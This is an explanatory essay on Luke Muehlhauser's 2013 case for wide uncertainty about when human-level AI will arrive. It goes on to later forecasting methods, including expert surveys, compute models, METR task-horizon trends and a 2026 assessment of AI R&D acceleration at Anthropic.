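# Luke Muehlhauser's "When Will AI Be Created?" and the case for wide uncertainty about AI timelines

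## What the 2013 essay asked and what it concluded

In May 2013, Luke Muehlhauser published *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay about forecasting when machines will be as intelligent as people. He reviewed the usual forecasting methods, judged each of them weak, and concluded that nobody had grounds for confidence in an early date or a very late one. He therefore argued for wide uncertainty about AI timelines, which are predictions of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

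From 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. The group was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until late 2012. It then took its present name and sold its annual conference, and by the following spring it was turning to mathematical research, as Muehlhauser told readers of the *MIRI May Newsletter* (2013). How such a group should spend its money depends on when AI will arrive. Research that pays off in forty years is a poor investment if AI is ten years off, as is a crash programme if AI is a century off.

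The essay appeared on MIRI's blog on 15 May 2013, in a week when several magazines had discussed the subject. Muehlhauser opened with three of their writers. Kevin Drum in *Mother Jones* expected AIs as smart as humans by 2040, and Karl Smith at *Forbes* and "M.S." at *The Economist* seemed roughly to agree with him. Muehlhauser added Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of a widely read computer science magazine, who had named 2045. The agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the forecasts may rest on one argument. Drum extrapolated his date from computer hardware, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, and Smith and M.S. may mostly have been endorsing Drum.

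Muehlhauser had already worked out much of his reasoning with Anna Salamon, a researcher at the same institute, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in a 2012 academic collection. They argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and listed developments that might slow progress or speed it up. The essay repeats some of that list, including an end to Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the collapse of society.

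### What counts as "AI"

By "AI," Muehlhauser meant human-level AI, which can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, whatever goes on inside it. He also called this "strong AI," a phrase philosophers often use for a different idea, that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind.

That is still too loose to forecast. Which people, and how much of their work? Survey writers have tried to tighten it with the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which they define by performance in human jobs or tasks. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, for a survey they published in 2014, took it to mean a machine that could do most of the jobs people do, and do them no worse than a typical person. "Most" and "typical" leave a good deal open, and Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, put numbers on them. On his version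 a machine counts as HLMI if it meets four conditions:

- it can do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list;
- in each, it performs at least as well as the median worker paid to do that job;
- it needs no more than six months of training;
- it costs no more than 10,000 times what that worker costs.

The last condition is very generous, since it lets a machine doing a $50,000-a-year job cost $500 million a year. HLMI in this sense could therefore exist in a laboratory long before an employer had any reason to buy it.

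Muehlhauser said the numbers should depend on what one is worried about. Someone interested in unemployment might instead ask when a machine could do 70% of occupations, with a year of training, at the cost of a human worker. For someone worried about losing control of AI, a few jobs matter more (AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis), and the test might be whether a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker with a month of training, at any price. Machines that meet these two standards could arrive decades apart. Most published forecasts do not define the machine this precisely, so two people who give different years may not actually disagree.

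"Human-level" is also a slightly misleading name for any milestone defined by a long list of jobs. Machines improve faster at some jobs than at others, so by the time one matches the median worker in the last occupation needed to reach 95%, it will probably be far better than any human in many of the others.

### The conclusion

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, summarised the essay in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to her summary, Muehlhauser held that the evidence justifies uncertainty, and that one should not be confident either that human-level AI is less than 30 years away or that it is more than 100 years away. Counted from 2013, those limits are 2043 and 2113.

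Muehlhauser argued for wide uncertainty because he thought expert surveys, hardware trends and software trends each failed to establish when AI would be created. Informed people gave estimates ranging from a few decades to a thousand years. Most of the analyses that AI Impacts lists, which go back to 1970, argue for a particular year or a fairly narrow range, but it lists Muehlhauser's as an argument for uncertainty.

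The essay also recommended ways to forecast better. By Grace's account, these included making predictions numerical, looking for concrete signposts, pooling many people's predictions and breaking a complicated question into simpler ones. In a follow-up post on MIRI's blog (24 May 2013), Muehlhauser returned to numerical predictions and pooling. He cited ACE, a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, as an example of both.

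### The claim in numbers

Muehlhauser's first piece of advice can be applied to his own conclusion. A forecaster who does not know when AI will arrive can assign some probability to the 2030s, some to the 2040s, and some to "never". Let F(t) be the probability that AI arrives within t years of 2013. F starts at zero and never decreases. The median is the value of t at which F reaches one half, when AI is as likely as not to have arrived. A 70% interval is a range of years that the forecaster thinks has a 70% chance of containing the date, usually with 15% on each side.

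"Confident" needs a number too. Take 70%, purely for illustration. The first half of the claim then becomes

F(30) < 0.7.

The second half concerns the chance that AI takes more than 100 years, which is 1 − F(100). That must also stay below 0.7, so

F(100) > 0.3.

These are loose limits. To see how loose, suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it has not arrived already. This is a crude assumption, since it ignores any build-up of progress, but it has the advantage of a single unknown, the yearly rate r. The formula is

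F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt),

and the median is ln 2 divided by r, or about 0.693/r.

Putting t = 30 into the first limit gives r < 0.040, and putting t = 100 into the second gives r > 0.0036. The yearly chance must therefore be between about 0.36% and 4.0%, which puts the median between 17 and 194 years after 2013. The table shows both extremes and a case between them whose median is 2065.

| Constant chance per year | Median year | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2113 |
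|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (highest allowed) | 2030 | 66% | 70% | 98% |
| 1.3% | 2065 | 30% | 33% | 74% |
| 0.36% (lowest allowed) | 2207 | 9% | 10% | 30% |

So two people could both accept Muehlhauser's conclusion and have medians 177 years apart. One would think Drum's date of 2040 more likely right than wrong, while the other would give it one chance in eleven. Neither could state the date as a confident prediction, which was roughly how the magazines had been treating it.

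The threshold makes a large difference. At 50% instead of 70%, the claim is that the median lies between 2043 and 2113, whatever the shape of the distribution. At 90%, with a constant rate, the median can be anything from 9 to about 660 years away, and hardly any forecaster would break the rule.

The assumed shape of the distribution also matters. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution, in which the yearly chance falls as the wait gets longer. The reasoning is that a problem still unsolved after sixty years of work is probably harder than one unsolved after ten. They were modelling a slightly different event, the appearance of a clear sign that human-level AI is imminent. AI Impacts gives their median as about 60 years, based on the roughly 60 years since the field began. In the simplest version of such a model, the chance of success within t more years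 is t/(60 + t). This gives 33% at 30 years and 63% at 100 years, both well within the limits. If the steepness of the Pareto curve can vary and the 70% threshold is kept, the allowed medians range from 16 years to about 340. The long tail accounts for most of the difference, because a Pareto curve can put 30% on the first century and still have a median centuries later.

Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the two limits do not restrict the median. A forecaster could put 50% on the first five years and 35% on dates after 2043 and still satisfy both. So could someone who was 95% sure that AI would arrive between 2050 and 2100, because the limits, read literally, rule out only confidence that AI is under 30 years away or over 100 years away. The call for wide uncertainty is a stronger claim than these limits, and it needs the essay's other argument, that none of the available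 methods can pick out a narrow range anywhere.

Muehlhauser's own numbers were wide in this stronger sense. In 2015 he gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years. He called it unstable and thought he might well have said 15 to 90 years if he had forgotten his answer and been asked again. If the remaining 30% is split evenly between the two sides, the first interval almost exactly matches a constant yearly chance of 1.6%, with a median about 43 years out, in the late 2050s. He may not have reasoned that way, but his interval is about as spread out as a forecast from someone who expected the same small chance every year and claimed to know nothing else about the timing.

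He had already given a single figure in an online discussion a few months after the essay came out. His median was about 2065, assuming no general halt to science, and he recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had one around 2035. Both medians fit easily within the essay's limits. The person he was talking to expected AI by about 2025 and asked what MIRI would have done differently if it had believed the same. Muehlhauser answered that it would have dropped its longer-term investments, including research on AI forecasting, and tried to persuade wealthy donors that AI was very near. He said it would have spent the money on hiring the best mathematicians willing to work on making AI safe.

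## Why surveys, hardware trends and past forecasts left the date open

Muehlhauser's call for wide uncertainty depends on his judgement that none of the usual forecasting methods could narrow the date. The evidence for that judgement dates from 2012 to 2016, before modern language models, and MIRI's view has since changed a lot. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI writes that it would be surprised if superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people, were more than twenty years away. A forecaster in 2013 had to work from expert opinion, the record of earlier predictions and the falling price of computers.

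### Asking the experts

Surveys of AI experts have a sampling problem. Someone who thinks human-level AI is close has more reason to enter the field, attend a conference on the subject and answer a survey than someone who thinks the idea is silly. Muehlhauser suspected this bias made the surveys of little use.

The early surveys gave him good reason. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran an online survey that drew 888 answers from "friends", a group that AI Impacts could not identify more precisely. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the full report on the pair's own survey, describes two polls taken at conferences. At Dartmouth College in 2006, 123 people said when they thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Some 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, researchers polled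 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), work that aims directly at human-level AI. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The two polls differed somewhat in their questions and much more in their audiences.

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group was made up of 100 living authors from a list of the most cited in AI. In his 2015 review, Muehlhauser wrote that this was the only poll that reached mostly AI scientists, did not rely on enthusiasts for human-level AI, and chose its sample by an objective rule. Twenty-nine of the 100 replied. Each gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without a major negative disruption.

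| Chance that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The standard deviations measure how far the experts disagreed with one another, not how unsure each of them was. The medians suggest that a typical respondent was fairly sure, since only 46 years separate the 10% date from the 90% date. Someone with those views would stay within the essay's limits of 30 and 100 years but still be much more confident than Muehlhauser. Bostrom thought the medians left too little chance of a late arrival, and the disagreement among the experts supports him. An expert with a 46-year range is probably overconfident if equally qualified colleagues give dates a century apart.

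The published dates may also be too early. Across all four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents said the chance would never reach 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To see how much such refusals mattered, they picked 17 of the top-100 authors who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than the rest of their group. This slightly eases the worry that refusals made the dates too early, but two answers are too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to gauge opinion and that nobody should treat the results as well-founded predictions.

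The economist Robin Hanson got very different results by asking researchers how far their own part of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human level. Most said 10% or less, and 5% was a common answer. They also tended to say progress was not speeding up. At a steady pace, 10% in 20 years means 200 years for the whole distance, and 5% means 400. Grace, who described the survey in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, put the implied wait at about 200 years.

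Hanson asked researchers about something they had watched happen, which is an advantage. But his sample was only the people he happened to ask, and small differences in their answers greatly change the estimated date. His method also assumes that the next two centuries will resemble the past 20 years. It is hard to say which survey people should have trusted more in 2014. Hanson's implied a wait of two centuries or more, while the other put the median date under 40 years away. This gap is some of the best evidence from the period that expert opinion could not settle the date.

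Grace still thought Muehlhauser dismissed the surveys too quickly. She argued in the reading group that the sampling bias was probably no more than a few decades, and that one could estimate it by comparing predictions from people who ought to be very optimistic with predictions from people who ought to be less so. AI Impacts (2015) found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Grace added that the direction of the bias is known. If optimists are over-represented, the dates are too early, and a survey still gives an upper bound on the chance of AI by a given year. For example, when experts put a 10% chance on AI by 2022, the true chance is probably no higher.

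This is a good answer to the sampling problem. Moving the top-100 median three decades later gives 2080, a rough but usable estimate. But comparing groups cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Another participant pointed out that eminent physicists, including Lord Kelvin, had declared human flight impossible, and that a single insight can make a distant technology imminent. If that were true of AI, the experts could be too pessimistic and Grace's bound would fail.

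### The record of past predictions

A forecaster can also take the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the present case and looking at how similar forecasts have turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) did this with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date. Armstrong turned each date into a single year, usually by taking the middle of a range, and had to judge how to treat phrases such as "during this century".

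The experts' dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Still, 21 of the 62 expert predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because that is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of this habit. They found no support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

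They also reported that experts and non-experts expected AI almost equally far in the future, and took this as a hint that both were guessing in the same way. That comparison should now carry little weight, because Grace reported an error in the paper on the AI Impacts blog in May 2016 (AI Impacts 2016). Two months later, Muehlhauser cut a phrase about experts and novices from a passage by Grace quoted in his review. The scatter in the experts' dates and the argument about why experts should do badly at this task don't depend on the comparison.

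That argument comes from psychological research on when expertise works. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, learn quickly whether they were right, can break the problem into parts and have objective ways to analyse it. Weather forecasters work under these conditions every day. Someone predicting human-level AI is forecasting a unique event and may go a whole career without learning whether the forecast was any good. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of the task that clearly favoured the experts, which was that people expect and tolerate errors.

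Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala distinguished between "grind" and "insight". People are reasonably good at predicting work that needs only effort and money, such as the release of a video game, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predicted when the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would be resolved. A narrow forecast for AI therefore needs a good argument that only grind remains, and most of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied offered none.

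Muehlhauser suggested a more charitable reason for the bump. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that ten years is the soonest reasonable prediction, and that going beyond fifty would be overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. They will then name dates 10 to 50 years ahead whatever the year. The record fits this fairly well. By his reading of Grace's chart, the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year, and in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead.

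A receding date suggests that forecasters had learned little from half a century of research about how much work remained. It does not prove that they were irrational, because someone who gives AI the same small chance of arriving every year will also name a later median each year until it arrives. The predictions were also less independent than their number implies. About 70% of the individual forecasts in Grace's chart came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

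In 2016 Muehlhauser went back to the original sources to check whether AI researchers had always been far too optimistic, which would be a reason to add decades to their forecasts. He found a real peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, but concluded that people commonly exaggerate how extreme its best-known predictions were. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow tasks. In an early-1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, almost all participants expected human-level computing to be more than twenty years away.

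In 1959 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means some time between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would happen within a hundred years at all, which he thought only more likely than not. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser wrote both reviews, quotes this condition, but a retelling can drop it and make the forecast look like a plain miss. Past failures are a good reason to distrust narrow ranges like Good's, but not to be confident that AI is a century away.

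### The argument from hardware

Computer hardware had something the other methods lacked, a long series of measurements. This mattered because the most thorough review of old technology forecasts that Muehlhauser knew of had found quantitative trends more accurate than expert judgement. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. The argument has four steps:

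1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, in operations per second.
2. Find how much computation a given sum of money buys today, and how fast that amount is growing.
3. Extend the trend to the year when the money will buy as much computation as a brain does.
4. Assume that human-level AI will arrive around then, perhaps with some years added for writing the software.

The third step is simple arithmetic. If the brain does B operations per second, the money buys C today, and C doubles every d years, then the wait is

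t = d × log₂(B/C).

If the brain does a thousand times more computation than a given budget buys, closing the gap takes about ten doublings in computing power per dollar, or 20 years if each doubling takes two. If the estimate of the brain was too low by a factor of a million, that adds only about twenty more doublings, or 40 years. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the estimate, even a huge error about the brain shifts the date only moderately, which helps to explain why hardware forecasts so often land in the same century.

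Forty years is still a large error when trying to name a decade, and published estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser's 2015 review quotes several results, mostly from AI Impacts.

| Basis of the estimate | Price of brain-equivalent computing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's method, applied in 2015 | about $3 an hour | already available |
| Moravec's own forecast from 2009 | $1,000 for the computer | 2029 to 2039 |
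| Assumptions from a workshop on copying brains into software | $100 an hour | 2027, 2043 or 2055 |

Two more estimates on the list gave about 2019 and a range from 2042 to 2087. The first row is the most telling, because by Moravec's method a computer to match the brain cost less than the US minimum wage in 2015, yet nobody had human-level AI. Either the method greatly underestimated the brain's computation or hardware alone was not enough, and the fourth step fails in both cases.

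Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser talked to thought the bottleneck was software rather than hardware. He gave the example of the honeybee: engineers had probably had as much computing power as a bee's brain for quite a while, but they still could not build a tiny robot that survives outdoors on its own, finds its own energy and builds a home with others. Some hardware forecasters added extra years to allow for software, but every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. The precise hardware trend then no longer determines the date. Armstrong and Sotala had the same objection to what they called "Moore's law hence AI" arguments, which treat the whole problem as a matter of sustained effort without showing that no insight is missing.

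Hardware forecasts agreed quite closely with expert surveys, but this agreement justifies only a little more trust in them, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's work was well known and may have shaped what the experts believed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once thought Kurzweil's dates so absurdly precise that no sound method could have produced them. In *On being wrong about AI*, he counts Kurzweil among the few who foresaw how far neural networks would go.

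### Why not extrapolate software instead?

If software is the bottleneck, progress toward AI is hard to measure, because software has no units comparable to those for hardware, such as operations per second per dollar. A chess program's rating is a poor guide to how well computers translate Russian, and neither chess ratings nor translation quality shows how far away human-level AI is. Software also tends to improve less smoothly than hardware, because a good idea can produce a sudden jump after years of little change.

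Software progress is hard to separate from hardware progress. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off when researchers ran certain algorithms on graphics chips designed for other purposes, and it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the chips. Many combinations of software and hardware can produce the same performance, because a better algorithm can make up for a slower computer or vice versa. By 2015, few people had tried to measure software trends over time. Muehlhauser named one study, by Grace in 2013, and saw no clear way to extrapolate the advances that mattered most.

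### Events that could break a trend

Even a good trend can stop, and the essay named eight developments that might change the pace of AI over several decades. Four would slow it down: an end to Moore's law, running out of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and a decision to hold back, perhaps for safety. The other four would probably speed it up: quantum computing, enhanced human abilities, a breakthrough in neuroscience that revealed the brain's algorithms, and a "tipping point in development incentives".

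Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume there would be no major negative disruptions. The respondents' dates therefore leave out the chance of a collapse. A complete forecast would include that chance, which would make late dates more likely.

The tipping point turned out to be the most important item. In 2015, Muehlhauser wrote that it may have been happening as he was writing the essay. He took the explanation from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. A small improvement to a technology that works only in the laboratory can produce a paper, but once the technology works well enough to sell, the same improvement can be worth a great deal of money, which pays for more research that leads to further improvements. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

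This weakens any forecast based on the field's past speed, especially Hanson's. His respondents described 20 years in which AI had relatively little funding. If spending was about to rise steeply, 5% progress in 20 years was a poor guide to the next 20, and an estimate of 200 or 400 years was probably much too long.

### Four remedies

Muehlhauser did not think forecasters should give up. The four remedies he recommended each address a fault in the existing methods.

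With numerical forecasts, later readers would not have to guess what "within thirty years" meant, and they could score the forecaster. Aggregation, the pooling of many people's estimates, cancels out some individual errors. Nine days after the essay, Muehlhauser invited readers to try it through DAGGRE, a forecasting project at George Mason University. MIRI's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013) explains that the project was about to switch from geopolitics to science and technology. However, pooling does little to correct an error that everyone shares, so it would not have corrected for the optimists in the surveys.

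Signposts, the intermediate events a forecaster expects along the way, supply some of the missing feedback. In 2015, someone who measured progress by video games might have watched for an AI that could beat people at every Atari 2600 game, and then at every PlayStation 3 game. If the first came much sooner than expected, that person would have reason to predict earlier dates for the later events.

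Decomposition means splitting the question into smaller ones that people can answer better. A participant in Grace's reading group wanted dozens of specialists to forecast AI's component technologies one by one, starting with tasks such as recognising every object in a room. Another replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this rigorously enough to be useful. When Muehlhauser discussed timelines with other people, he sometimes changed their minds about one part of their reasoning, such as what to learn from failed predictions, but their overall date rarely moved. The date may never have depended on the parts they discussed, and he thought this might be true of his own forecasts as well.

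In the 2015 review, Muehlhauser answered the question of what anyone knew about AI timelines with "Very little." He predicted confidently that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, though he admitted that this rested partly on a gut feeling about how much AI systems still could not do. In calendar years, his 70% interval ran from 2025 to 2135, but on another day he might have given 2030 to 2105, which would have moved the far end by thirty years without any new evidence about AI.

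## What later forecasting methods found

In the decade after Muehlhauser's reviews, other researchers tried his remedies on a much larger scale, pooling thousands of opinions and splitting the question into measurable inputs. Their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2164, but the two extremes do not directly contradict each other because they refer to very different milestones.

### Larger surveys

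Müller and Bostrom had 29 replies from their best group. Katja Grace and her co-authors got far more by writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they were interested in human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares three rounds of this survey. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than earlier ones because unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers asked a separate group about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

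| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%.

The two milestones are nearly the same event, because a job is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they had the other group think about particular occupations first, including one likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to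 mind obstacles that people miss when they think about tasks in general.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put that point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance of HLMI by certain years put it 34 years away. With effects this large, 2047 is a poor summary of what AI researchers believe. The bigger sample made the average more precise, but individual answers still varied widely.

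Grace and colleagues also asked a version of Hanson's question, about how far respondents' own areas had come toward human-level performance. If progress continued at a steady pace, the median answer implied reaching that level in 19 years, whereas Hanson's small sample had implied two centuries or more.

Forecasts still depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals worried about the technology. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

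### Cotra's model and Davidson's base rates

Moravec had based his forecast on when computer hardware would match the brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised this approach in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

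Nobody knows how much computation that is, so she used several biological comparisons. The lowest was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She put most of her weight between the two, on neural networks roughly as powerful as a brain that learn from amounts of data extrapolated from existing systems. The largest affordable training run in year t is then

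S(t) × H(t) × A(t),

where S is the money spent on it, H is the number of operations a dollar buys and A is the saving from better algorithms. Transformative AI becomes affordable when this product passes the requirement. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Her worst input was A, for which she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The only study she had to go on, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found a halving time of about 16 months for image recognition, and she chose a slower rate. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Suppose that spending doubles every two years, and that computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half. Effective computation then doubles 1.3 times a year, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude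 closes in 26 years. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubles every eight months, the rate rises to 2.4 doublings a year and the gap closes in 14 years.

Most of her other inputs held up reasonably well, so one bad rate caused much of the error. Her 2022 revision raised that rate and made about five other changes, all of which brought the date forward. A model with that many adjustable parts can produce quite different dates even when no single choice is obviously unreasonable.

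Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took the outside view in 2021 and ignored how capable AI systems were. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt. If the first attempt had a 1 in 300 chance, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed, then after n failures the next has a chance of 1/(300 + n). This gives about 4% for the years from 2020 to 2036. Davidson raised the figure to 8% because research effort and computing power had been growing, so a recent year counted as more than one attempt. His estimate for 2100 was about 20%. Taken alone, that would break Muehlhauser's rule against confidence in a very late date, since it leaves nearly 80% for AI arriving after 2100 or never. The method's weakness is that its answer depends mostly on the starting odds, and 1 in 300 is based on a judgement about which projects resemble AI.

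### Task length as a signpost

Muehlhauser had found no unit for measuring software progress, but in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. In the first results, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models released since 2024, the doubling time was closer to four months.

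A forecaster can turn this into a date by counting doublings, as in the hardware argument, until the horizon seems long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this for the Automated Coder, its term for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years of work to one, and put the doubling time at four months.

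The 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over ten doublings, or until autumn 2029 at four months each. Reaching three working years would take until spring 2030. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, earlier than either, because in his model the doublings can speed up.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that one of the method's main weaknesses is uncertainty about how much the growth in horizons will speed up. They also do not know which horizon is enough to replace engineers, or whether any finite horizon is. The test's tasks were also becoming too short to measure the newest models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours.

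People outside the group expected slower growth. In spring 2026, a panel estimated when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), and 2037 among the public. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, so their answer of 2030 suggests they expected the trend to slow or were allowing for the chance that it would.

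In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the gain over working without it is u − 1, and the method has this gain grow exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The current speed-up is the weakest input. Using Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would move the date to spring 2030, and using the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported would move it to September 2027.

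A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging, though the same few people chose the inputs for each method. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches people generally was 2028. The group published a new model in December 2025, and its forecasts from then on can be compared using the same milestone, the Automated Coder.

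| Forecaster | Median in Dec 2025 | Median in Apr 2026 | Median in Aug 2026 | 80% interval in Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 to Apr 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | June 2027 to Oct 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 to Jan 2050 |

The three forecasters use the same model and mostly the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's interval covers about three years and Lifland's covers 43. Measured trends had moved the early end of the forecasts close to the present but did not determine how much probability belonged in the late tail.

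### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

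The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

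METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). That fits Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

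Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to rely on a noisy trend and the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence.

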